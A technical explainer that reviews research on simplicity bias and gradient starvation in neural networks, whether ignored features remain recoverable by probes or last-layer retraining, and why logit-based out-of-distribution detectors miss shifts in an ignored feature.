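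In LSN without the noise, G is 1/4 for a unit that responds only to the linear coordinate, 1/8 for one that responds only to the slab, and about 0.18 for one halfway between. So a unit with a positive output weight that starts on the slab can increase G by turning towards the linear coordinate, and it keeps turning until it gets there.

Units grow exponentially, which magnifies the differences between them. By the time the fastest unit has grown 10,000-fold, one that grows at half the rate has grown only 100-fold. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, for general datasets, the units that matter gather around the few directions where G is largest in magnitude. The data determine these directions, and adding units doesn't create new ones.

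The proof follows training to its end only for a special pattern. In two of the coordinates, positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative examples around (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no linear boundary separates the classes. In the limit, a large network behaves like one with four hidden units, which point in the four best directions. The proof assumes that the four-unit network settles into a symmetric solution, and simulations support this assumption.

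Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the network forgetting the features that its random starting weights gave it, but they prove only that all weights except the useful ones become a vanishing share of the total. Under cross-entropy loss, the useful weights keep growing, so the others can become negligible without shrinking.

Researchers looked for forgetting in a deep network by training a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. At intervals during training, they fitted a linear classifier to the last layer's activations and tested whether it could recognise the photographs when the digits no longer matched. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

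With a mild penalty on large weights, the linear classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without the penalty, its accuracy didn't fall, but its weights became much larger. The network seems to have weakened the information about the photographs without erasing it.

### Learning in stages

When training starts from small weights, the loss often falls in rapid drops separated by long plateaus. One explanation is saddle-to-saddle dynamics. On a plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss could still fall in some directions. When the weights escape, the network starts to use a new direction or group of units, then slows down near another saddle point. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang,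 Saxe and Latham, 2026), cited in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), attributes a simplicity bias to these dynamics in its title. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape in deeper networks and finds a bias towards low rank, meaning that the weights act along only a few directions.

Learning in stages would help explain why networks ignore some complex features and learn others. If the first feature brings the loss close to zero, learning another can barely reduce it further, but if many errors remain, a later stage can add another feature. This fits the coloured-border experiment by Truong and Truong, where the networks failed to learn anything useful about the photographs only when the border always matched the class.

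Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then variances and correlations, and only later more intricate statistics. The features of LSN fit this order, because the linear coordinate has a different average in each class while the slab differs only in its variance. Other research finds that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Biderman and colleagues note that neither finding is simply a generalisation of the other, and they leave open whether one theory could cover both. An order of learning also doesn't explain why a network would stop before the later stages, and explaining that still requires something like gradient starvation.

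The optimiser may matter too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studied one-hidden-layer networks trained on Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one that was closer to optimal. Yet Adam made no difference in the experiments of Shah and colleagues or those of Pezeshki and colleagues. One possible reason is that a straight boundary separated the classes perfectly in those experiments, whereas Gaussian clusters overlap, so a better boundary can still reduce the loss.

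### What remains unproved

The theorems make different assumptions, and none of them describes an ordinary image classifier.

| Result | Network | Starting weights | Loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, on LSN | one hidden layer, finite width | very small | hinge | slab weights smaller than linear weights by a factor of about √d |
| Gradient starvation (2020) | any depth, infinite width, almost linear in its weights | large enough that they hardly move | cross-entropy with weight decay | a stronger feature reduces the response to a weaker one |
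| Dependence on a projection | one hidden layer, infinite width | rich regime | cross-entropy | no response to the complex features in the limit |
| Data that one cut can't separate | one hidden layer, finite width | very small | cross-entropy | only the directions learned early keep a share of the weights |

The 2020 theorem on gradient starvation covers networks with many layers, but it assumes that the weights hardly move, which excludes much of what deep networks do in practice. Morwani and colleagues write that the training of deeper networks is not understood well enough to extend their proof. The two-step explanation is therefore plausible but unproved for the ResNets and DenseNets tested on MNIST-CIFAR. It fits one 2020 experiment particularly well, in which a network that had first learned a 7-slab kept using it after a linear coordinate became available. This is expected if the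 outcome depends on which feature the network starts learning first.

The assumptions about starting weights and step size may also matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy was 85.0% for the smallest starting weights and 58.6% for the largest, although all the networks fitted the training data. With a well-tuned recipe that included a higher learning rate and weight decay, accuracy was 94.2% whatever the size of the starting weights. So theories that rely on tiny steps from a particular starting scale may not describe well-tuned training. Das and colleagues did not measure which features the networks used. In the 2020 experiments, however, the invariance persisted with starting weights ten times larger or smaller than usual.

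Theorem 1 doesn't include weight decay, so the unused slab weights keep roughly their starting size. With weight decay, a weight that receives no gradient would shrink a little at every step, and the network's faint response to the slab would gradually disappear.

The result for noisy LMS-7 is harder to explain. The ambiguous training examples start out with small margins, so their gradient did not fade early, yet the networks memorised many of them instead of learning a slab. Perhaps the slab's gradient cancels across examples, as in LSN, while memorising one example doesn't require agreement with any other. The theorems on LSN, on projections and on data that one cut can't separate all assume that the simple features can classify every training example, so they don't cover this case. The compression account of Marty and colleagues allows for less accurate simple features, but it predicts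 the outcome from the amount of data without modelling how the weights change during training.

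## When is the complex feature still encoded inside the network?

A network's internal activations can still encode a feature that its output ignores. The shuffling tests of Shah and colleagues measured only the output, so they don't show whether a ResNet that classifies by the digit never responds to the photograph, or responds to it in earlier layers and discards that information in the last one. A new last layer may be enough to recover the information if the earlier layers encode it; otherwise, those layers have to change too.

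### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The activations that enter the last layer are often called the representation, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. Suppose a network for MNIST-CIFAR has only two such activations. The first, h₁, is 1 for the digit 0 and −1 for the digit 1. The second, h₂, is 1 for an automobile and −1 for a truck. Suppose also that the difference between the two logits is

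4h₁ + 0h₂

Replacing an automobile with a truck changes h₂ but not the output. The representation still encodes the vehicle perfectly, so a new last layer with weights 0 and 4 would classify vehicles without changing the earlier layers. If h₂ were instead a second copy of the digit, no choice of last-layer weights would recover the vehicle.

Real networks can encode a lot of information that they don't use to make predictions. A ResNet-18 passes 512 activations to its last layer. With two classes, the probabilities depend on a single weighted sum of these, so the activations can change along 511 independent directions without affecting the confidence.

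So if the representation doesn't change with a feature, the output can't change either, but an unchanged output says little about the representation.

### What probes and last-layer retraining can show

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they encode a feature. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the feature from those activations. Most probes are linear. Last-layer retraining applies the same procedure to the final representation, then replaces the original last layer with the probe.

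The probe needs images in which the digit is unrelated to the vehicle, unlike those used to train the original network. If every 0 appeared with an automobile, the probe could distinguish automobiles from trucks by the digit alone. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the type of vehicle, but not that it uses this information to make predictions.

Decoding a feature from a network doesn't show that training put the information there. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image networks with random weights and could decode colour, shape and texture well above chance. They could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. In another dataset, large letters were made of small copies of other letters, and probes on the same untrained layer identified both the large and the small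 letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. A probe result therefore needs a baseline, such as an untrained network or one trained on a task for which the feature isn't useful.

If a linear probe fails to find the complex feature, the network may still encode it in an earlier layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't use. A more powerful probe can check for the second possibility, but it may compute the feature from leftover traces of the input, just as a large probe trained on raw pixels would be a new image classifier.

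Comparing whole representations is a poor substitute for probing, because a similarity score could easily miss a feature that a network encodes. Hermann and Lampinen trained some networks to report both an easy and a hard feature. These networks encoded the hard feature, but their representations still closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone.

### Evidence that training suppresses the harder feature

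Hermann and Lampinen found the clearest case of lost information in small fully connected networks trained on strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, whether two particular bits differed (their XOR). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%.

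When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature, which was the better predictor. This resembles the result for noisy LMS-7, but here the researchers also probed the last hidden layer. They could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could decode the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. A linear probe might have missed the hard feature because XOR is not a linear function of the bits, but a probe with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better.

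A probe could still recover a single bit from the networks with about 80% accuracy, even when that bit's half of the string was irrelevant to the label. But if a probe gets each of two bits right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets their XOR right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A feature that depends on an exact combination of inputs can therefore become hard to recover even though the network still partly encodes every input.

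These networks had only 256 training examples, and a shortage of data favours simple features. In the same paper's image experiments, the suppression was partial. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode from two of its layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, texture was suppressed in the same way. In each pair, the suppressed feature had been harder to decode from the untrained network. ResNet-50 also favoured colour over shape and shape over texture.

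So training can reduce the information a network encodes about a feature, even when that feature predicts the label perfectly. But Hermann and Lampinen also report that suppressed features often remained partly decodable, which is consistent with the more optimistic results that followed.

### Evidence that a new last layer can recover it

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained small ResNets from random weights on three datasets modelled on MNIST-CIFAR. The top half of each image was a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half was a digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck), depending on the dataset. The bottom half always matched the label, while the top digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

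They then retrained the last layer on images in which the two halves were independent. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of top and bottom halves. A network that always follows the top digit scores 0%, because it gets every mismatched image wrong.

When the top digit always matched the label, the original networks scored 0%. This alone doesn't prove that they ignored the bottom half entirely, since a network that gave it a little weight would also score 0%. With a new last layer, accuracy was high for the digits and the clothing but not for the vehicles. When the top digit matched the label 99% or 95% of the time, networks with a new last layer did almost as well on all three datasets as a network trained with the top half blacked out.

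Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a control that changes how to read these results. They trained a network on the top digits alone, so it had no reason to learn about the bottom half, and then retrained its last layer on the full images. It reached 92.5% on 7 versus 9, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, where chance is 50%. The networks trained on both halves with perfect correlation did about as well on clothing and vehicles, and clearly better only on 7 versus 9, at 99%.

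Given the control, the experiment gives no reason to think that training at perfect correlation taught the network anything about the redundant feature when that feature was clothing or vehicles. The good result for clothing may come from the filters that distinguish a 0 from a 1. These respond to edges and strokes, which presumably help to distinguish a coat from a dress too. Someone who only wants to recover the information may not care where it came from. At 99% and 95% correlation, the networks beat the control on all three datasets, so they must have learned the harder feature.

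In a second experiment, recovery weakened as the correlation rose. A small convolutional network sorted coloured handwritten digits into five classes, each containing two digits and usually shown in its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer.

| Share of training images with the class's usual colour | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
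| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any link between colour and class scored 94.5%. As the link strengthens, the original network's accuracy falls sharply well before the information about the digit disappears. With a 95% link, the network classifies fewer than half of the worst group correctly, but a new last layer brings it close to the best possible result. Even with a 100% link, most of the information about the digit is available, although any network trained on digit images might provide some of it.

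### Partial recovery on MNIST-CIFAR

Two further studies used versions of MNIST-CIFAR with more classes, and both recovered part of the information about the photographs.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, each shown with a digit. In training, automobiles and cats always came with a 1, and trucks and dogs with a 2, so the digit narrowed the choice to two classes and the network needed the photograph to choose between them. It learned to use both features in this way. In tests with every combination of digit and photograph, it classified 99% of the dogs shown with a 1 as cats.

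The network's accuracy in these tests was 49.24%. Training a new last layer raised this to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Du also measured how often the network got the broad category (vehicle or animal) right. This was 96.83% before retraining, 97.55% after it and 98.30% for the network trained on photographs alone. Dividing the overall accuracies by these figures gives the accuracy among images placed in the right category, which was 51%, 70% and 89% respectively.

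The network thus fully learned to tell vehicles from animals, which the digit couldn't do. The digit already separated automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs, and for these distinctions a new last layer closed about half of the gap between chance and the best result. Du suggests that the earlier layers may have lost the rest. The result doesn't carry over directly to the original MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit alone determines the label.

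In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) paired each of the ten digits with one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. One ResNet-18 processed the digit, another processed the photograph, and a single last layer received the activations of both. To test the photograph on its own, they replaced the digit's activations with the average activations over all digits.

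With its original last layer, the network then classified 51.9% of the photographs correctly. Chance is 10%, so its output depended on the photograph, even though the digit predicted the label perfectly. Retraining the last layer on the same data barely changed the accuracy. Retraining it on data with shuffled digits raised the accuracy to 65.1%, and a network trained on such data from the start reached 88.5%.

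This result is better than the probe accuracy of about 45% in the forgetting experiment described earlier, which also used ten classes but a single ResNet-18 for both images. Using separate networks may be one reason. A network that receives only photographs can't use its units for the digit, so whatever it learns early in training, before the gradient fades, has to be about photographs.

### Many copies of the simple feature

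Addepalli and colleagues propose the feature replication hypothesis to explain why the last layer uses mostly the simple feature even when the representation contains both. Under this hypothesis, many units in the representation encode the simple feature and only a few encode the complex one, so the simple feature has more combined influence on the output.

To test this, they trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 5. The 1s were mostly reddish and the 5s greenish, but shape was the more reliable clue. Of the 32 units in the representation, 26 were colour units, meaning their activation had a correlation of more than 90% with colour, and 4 were shape units, defined in the same way. The network was right on 99.9% of ordinary test images but only 59.1% of images with random colours.

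Their mathematical argument assumes that the last layer, too, converges to a maximum-margin classifier, which keeps every example at a safe distance from the boundary with the smallest total of squared weights. Suppose colour and shape are two numbers that predict the label equally well, each typically 1 for one class and −1 for the other. If each appears once in the representation, they get equal weights. If colour appears nine times and shape once, the cheapest solution spreads the weight evenly over all ten units, at 0.2 each. The score is then

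9 × 0.2 × colour + 0.2 × shape = 1.8 × colour + 0.2 × shape

A typical positive example has a score of 2. Changing its shape to that of the other class lowers the score to 1.6, which leaves the prediction the same. Changing its colour instead lowers the score to −1.6, which flips the prediction. By the same reasoning, 26 colour units and 4 shape units would give colour 6.5 times as much influence as shape.

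This explains how a last layer can follow the colour even though the shape is available and equally useful. But it doesn't explain complete invariance, because the weight on shape shrinks as the number of copies grows but never reaches zero. In the example above, the drop from 2 to 1.6 would be visible in the scores. The hypothesis therefore fits the ten-class network, whose output still responded to the photograph, better than the original two-class experiments, where Shah and colleagues found no response in the logits. It also doesn't explain why training produces so many copies. The count of 26 to 4 comes from one small network and depends on the correlation threshold the researchers chose.

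### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Most networks in practical use start from weights already trained on a large, varied dataset rather than from random weights. Such a network may encode the complex feature before it is trained on the task in which that feature is redundant.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background (water or land) as the spurious feature. When the background always matched the bird in training, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. But when the researchers put the birds on plain grey, the same network, with its last layer unchanged, reached 94%, about as good as a network trained on birds without backgrounds. So the output did depend on the bird, but the background had more influence when the two conflicted.

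They also found that the logit for a full picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If this holds, a change in the bird shifts the logit even when it doesn't change the prediction. Shah and colleagues found the opposite for photographs in MNIST-CIFAR.

Pretraining accounts for much of this. In the standard version of the task, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, retraining the last layer of a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Without pretraining, it rose from 6.9% to only 53.9%. An ImageNet network that had never trained on the bird pictures reached 88.7% with only a new last layer, so most of what the researchers recovered was already in the network before it learned the task.

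In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. Here, by contrast, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% even without pretraining. A likely reason is that gender is a poor shortcut, since just over half of the people without blond hair are women. A network would make many mistakes if it relied on gender alone, so it has to learn about hair.

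The same method helped with language tasks. BERT, a language model from 2018, tends to classify two sentences as contradictory if they contain words such as "no" or "never". Retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 65.9% to 74.7%. Retraining also raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% on a task of recognising toxic comments, where mentions of gender, race or religion were the misleading clue. These gains show that BERT's representation contained information that its original last layer underused, but they don't show that the output had ignored that information completely.

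Training only a new last layer also has limits in large image classifiers. On images whose texture suggests one object and whose shape suggests another, an ordinary ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with the usual textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset also followed the shape more often with a new last layer.

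Further training can degrade the features a network learned in pretraining. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) trained a pretrained ResNet-18 further on images that combined a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. They compared how accurately a linear classifier could recognise the photographs from the network's representation before and after this training. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 6.7 percentage points to a loss of 12, depending on how noisy the two features were.

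### Correlation and noise

The strength of the correlation matters because the complex feature can improve the network's predictions only on examples where the simple one predicts poorly. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out how much this slows learning. Each of their examples is a string of bits, and each feature is a function of some of the bits, such as whether the number of ones is odd or even. The core feature always matches the label, while the spurious feature, which uses fewer bits, matches it in a fraction λ of the examples.

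Suppose λ is 0.9 and the network has already learned the spurious feature as well as possible, so it gives 90% confidence to the class that this feature indicates. As before, an example's influence on the weights is one minus the probability of the correct class: 0.1 for the 90% of examples on which the spurious feature is right, and 0.9 for the other 10%. The average is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

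An untrained network gives both classes a probability of 50%, so every example has an influence of 0.5. The gradient for the core feature is therefore 0.18/0.5, or 36%, of what it would be without the spurious feature. In general, the fraction is 4λ(1 − λ), which is about 4% at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1.

This is also gradient starvation, but the formula shows that perfect correlation reduces the gradient to zero, which prevents learning, whereas a gradient at 4% of its normal size only delays it. With an endless supply of new examples, the networks trained by Qiu and colleagues eventually learned the core feature perfectly at λ = 0.99. In the vehicle images, a new last layer could likewise recover the vehicle when the digit matched the label 99% of the time, but not when it always did.

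Qiu and colleagues also found that individual units split into two groups, one for each feature. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. Their analysis suggests that a unit can't easily switch groups, because once its weights on the spurious bits are large enough, the gradient for its core weights is zero. A small network could then run out of units for the core feature. The analysis assumes the split into two groups, which Qiu and colleagues expect would be difficult to prove.

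Noise in the complex feature itself also matters. Ye and colleagues analysed a network with two linear layers that predicts a number from a core feature and a spurious one. Both are noisy, with variances that can be called C for the core feature and S for the spurious one. The training loss is lowest when the share of weight on the core feature is

S/(C + S)

The core feature gets 80% of the weight when the spurious feature is noisier (C = 1, S = 4), and 20% when the values are swapped.

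Suppose that the representation consists of this one mixture and that the spurious feature turns into pure noise after training. A new last layer can only rescale the mixture. To bring the core feature from 80% back to full strength, it has to multiply everything by 1.25, which gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.25. To bring it back from 20%, it has to multiply by 5, which gives the spurious feature a weight of 4, so the noise outweighs the signal. Ye and colleagues prove that when the core feature is the less noisy one, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + C/S times the best possible error, or 1.25 times in the first case, and that the error can be far larger when the core feature is noisier.

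Their experiments with real images followed this pattern. In the bird task, where the background didn't match the bird in 5% of the training pictures, they added label errors to make the bird less predictive of the label. Without added errors, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 1.8 points higher for the network trained on the task than for the pretrained network. With 10% label errors, it was 5.5 points lower.

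The theory makes no prediction for the original MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit and the vehicle both match the label perfectly. C and S are both zero, so the formula becomes 0/0 and any split of the weight would fit the data equally well. Both features are linear in this model, so neither is simpler, and the split must depend on something outside the model.

### Complexity and the amount of data

The difference in complexity between the core and spurious features affects which one the network learns first. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the network learned simpler spurious features earlier, so the core feature's gradient was reduced for more of training. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one noticeably slowed learning. With some kinds of features, the network learned both at the same time.

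Du reversed the roles of the digit and the photograph to check that complexity, rather than the choice of label, decided the order. This time four digits defined the classes, and the photograph only narrowed the choice to two. The network used the digit alone and was right 99.24% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. Because the digit already determined the class, the more complex photograph added no useful information.

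The compression account of Marty and colleagues combines complexity, reliability and the amount of data in one calculation. A complex rule becomes worthwhile when the bits it saves across all the examples exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. Suppose shape always predicts the label but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than colour. If colour is right 90% of the time, using shape saves 0.47 bits per example, so shape becomes worthwhile at about 21,000 examples. If colour is right 99% of the time, shape saves only 0.08 bits per example and becomes worthwhile at about 124,000 examples.

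Researchers can estimate how many bits a feature takes to describe by shuffling all the other features and measuring how quickly a new network learns from the one left intact. For each example, they measure how much worse the network's prediction is than the one it makes once fully trained, then add up these differences. This measure counts a feature as complex if it takes many examples to learn, and doesn't require counting the pieces of a decision boundary.

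More data doesn't always lead a network to use the intended feature. Marty and colleagues added a watermark to the edge of each image, chosen from a set of patterns that depended on where the image supposedly came from. Together with the other clues, the watermark allowed the best predictions, but a network had to memorise the patterns to use it. As the dataset grew, the networks came to rely on the shape of the digit and then on the watermark. A larger set of patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. So a network can fail to use the core feature when it has too little data, and can abandon that feature for a more complex one when the dataset is large enough.

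They measured only which feature the output used, not what a probe could have recovered. They also suggest, without testing it, that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn because the network has already learned some of the structure it needs. The bird experiments fit this suggestion, since training on the same pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% with pretraining and 6.9% without it.

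### The optimiser

The order in which a network learns features also depends on how the optimiser turns gradients into steps, so the choice of optimiser can affect simplicity bias. The gradient for a layer's weights forms a matrix, which usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. SGD moves the weights in proportion to these strengths, so a direction ten times as strong as another gets a step ten times as long. Muon, a recent optimiser that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used, makes the steps along all of these directions about equally long.

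*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses how the choice of optimizer affects learning in networks made up of linear layers. Under gradient descent, such a network learns its components in stages, from strongest to weakest. Under a simplified form of Muon, it learns them all at the same speed from the start, and the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to grow.

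They then trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position indicated the class. With SGD, the network relied almost entirely on the digit for much of its training. With Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier, and by the end it relied more on the pixel than on the digit. A single pixel is a weak signal compared with a whole digit, even though it might seem to be the simpler clue. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the result reversed, and training with Muon gave higher accuracy than training with SGD on digits without the pixel.

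So an optimiser without this simplicity bias helps preserve a complex feature when the simple one is dominant, but can do harm when the complex feature is already the stronger signal. The comparison used each network's best accuracy on images without the pixel at any point in training, which a user who didn't know about the pixel couldn't have measured. It tested the networks' outputs, not their representations. Muon also doesn't guarantee that a network will use the complex feature, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that it still left the CIFAR photographs in MNIST-CIFAR unused.

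Learning everything at once can also produce a representation that contains more but is less useful. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on a simple task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, using only some of the combinations. With SGD, the network learned the rule that all combinations shared and applied it correctly to the untrained ones. With simplified Muon, it memorised the training combinations and failed on the rest, and its shared layer used many more directions than the four the task required.

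### Conditions and results

The table compares the accuracy of the original output with that of a probe or a new last layer. The rows come from different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Conditions | Original output | Probe or new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bits, 256 examples; easy feature at least 80% reliable, hard one 90% | relies mainly on the easy feature | can't reliably recover the hard feature, even with a nonlinear probe |
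| Top digit always matches the label; bottom half is a 7 or 9 | 0% in the worst group | 99%, against 92.5% for a network trained on the top digits alone |
| Top digit always matches the label; bottom half is a vehicle | 0% in the worst group | about the same as the 61.4% for a network trained on the top digits alone |
| Top digit matches the label 95% or 99% of the time; bottom half is a vehicle | uses the vehicle too | close to the best possible |
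| Digit narrows four classes to two | 49.24% | 68.12%, against a best of 87.75% |
| Ten classes, digit always matches; separate networks for digit and photograph | 51.9% on photographs | 65.1%, against a best of 88.5% |
| Birds, background matches 95% of the time; pretrained | 74.9% in the worst group | 92.9% |
| Birds, background matches 95% of the time; random starting weights | 6.9% in the worst group | 53.9% |

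## Why can model scores carry no trace of a change in an ignored feature?

When a feature that the output ignores changes, a detector that reads the output can't respond, but one that reads the network's activations may.

### Common detector scores

Three common scores use only the logits a₁, …, a_K of a network with K classes, or the softmax probabilities p₁, …, p_K computed from them:

- maximum softmax probability: the largest of p₁, …, p_K
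- maximum logit: the largest of a₁, …, a_K
- energy: −log(exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

A low probability, a low maximum logit or a high energy counts as suspicious. The picture with a swan logit of 3 and a bear logit of 1 has a probability of 0.88, a maximum logit of 3 and an energy of −3.13. If the logits were 103 and 101, the probability would still be 0.88, but the maximum logit would be 103 and the energy −103.13. Unlike the other two scores, the softmax probability ignores the overall level of the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows why this can matter with an example in which a familiar image and an unfamiliar one have almost equal confidences (1.0 and 0.99) but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer score, the average gap between the largest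 logit and the others, which also uses only the logits.

Two other scores use h, the list of activations that enters the last layer:

- Mahalanobis distance: the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)
- nearest-neighbour distance: the distance from h to the k-th closest activations of a training example

Here μ_c is the average of h over the training examples of class c, and Σ describes how much the activations usually vary around these averages. A large distance counts as suspicious. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to this variation. If the activations are uncorrelated, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the score for an activation with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 1.

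Li and colleagues point out that a change that leaves h the same affects none of the five scores. If a change alters h but not the logits, only the first three scores stay the same.

### Why the scores keep the same distribution

Suppose every input consists of a simple feature s and a complex feature c, and the network is invariant to c. The logits then depend only on s, and so does any score T(s) computed from them.

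Now suppose the inputs shift from a distribution P to a distribution Q. The shift may change c in any way, and may change how c relates to s or to the label, but the distribution of s stays the same. Then for every threshold t,

Q(T(s) ≤ t) = P(T(s) ≤ t)

Both sides are the probability that s takes a value whose score is at most t. Since s has the same distribution under P and Q, the two probabilities are equal. The scores therefore have the same distribution before and after the shift.

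A random OOD score and a random ID score now come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be higher. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 (counting a tie as half), and the FPR@95 is 95%. This holds for any score computed from the logits, because the logits depend only on s. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of this shift would do no better than chance if its only input were the logits.

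Collecting more data doesn't help either. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes detectors that judge one input at a time from tests that compare a window of recent inputs with a reference set. Such a batch test can often find a shift too faint to show in any single input, because small differences add up, but here there is no difference to add up. If the inputs are independent draws, a test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm on 5% of shifted batches, regardless of batch size.

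### Networks that are almost invariant

A network may respond slightly to the complex feature. Suppose that changing c moves the score by at most ε. This can reverse the order of two scores only if they were already within ε of each other, which gives the bound

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ ½ × P(|T₁ − T₂| ≤ ε)

where T₁ and T₂ are the scores of two random ID inputs. If only 2% of such pairs are that close, the AUROC lies between 0.49 and 0.51. What matters is the size of the response relative to the ordinary spread of the scores. If a network gave almost every ID input the same score, even a tiny response could be enough to pick out the OOD inputs.

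A faint response to the ignored feature helps batch tests more than tests of single inputs. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the shift moves their average by one hundredth of a standard deviation. The AUROC is then 0.503, which is useless for judging single inputs. But a test that compares about 157,000 scores from before the shift with as many from after it would detect the change four times out of five, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If the scores were exactly invariant to the change, a larger batch would not help.

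Even networks that use many features show a local kind of near-invariance. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains that the maximum softmax probability is a single number, so at any given input it responds to a small change along only one direction in the space of activations. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 activations before its last layer, so small changes along the other 767 directions leave the confidence almost the same. The network's 1,000 logits are enough to preserve all 768 dimensions, but the information is lost when the maximum softmax probability reduces the logits to one number. This near-invariance is much weaker than ignoring a feature altogether, because the responsive direction differs from input to input and a large change in any direction can alter the confidence.

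### Two shifts in MNIST-CIFAR

In MNIST-CIFAR, every automobile is paired with a 0 and every truck with a 1. An idealised network that uses only the digit could have a logit difference (truck minus automobile) of −10 for every 0 and 10 for every 1. Its confidence would then be 99.995% on every image.

The first shift replaces only the photograph in each image, using one from another image picked at random, and the second replaces only the digit, using one from another image. Each image keeps its label in both shifts.

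| Image | Share in training data | Share after either shift | Logit difference | Prediction if the photographs moved | Prediction if the digits moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with automobile | 50% | 25% | −10 | right | right |
| 0 with truck | 0% | 25% | −10 | right | wrong |
| 1 with automobile | 0% | 25% | 10 | right | wrong |
| 1 with truck | 50% | 25% | 10 | right | right |

When the photographs move, each image keeps exactly the same score, and accuracy stays at 100%. When the digits move, the scores of individual photographs change, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. For example, an automobile that receives a 1 goes from −10 to 10. But half of all images still score −10 and half still score 10, so a monitor that tracks the pooled scores would show the same distribution and the same high confidence as before.

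Real logits vary more than this, but Shah and colleagues also found that shuffling the digits redistributed the existing logits at random between the two classes.

The table also shows that both shifts produce the same mixture of images and differ only in whether the label matches the digit or the photograph. So no method can distinguish the harmless shift from the harmful one without the labels, even if it can detect a change.

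A test on the raw images could detect both shifts, because a 0 never appeared with a truck in training, but it would have to examine the two halves of each image together. Shuffling only moves whole digits or whole photographs from one image to another, so the distribution of each half, and of each pixel, stays the same. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that check one variable at a time as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure".

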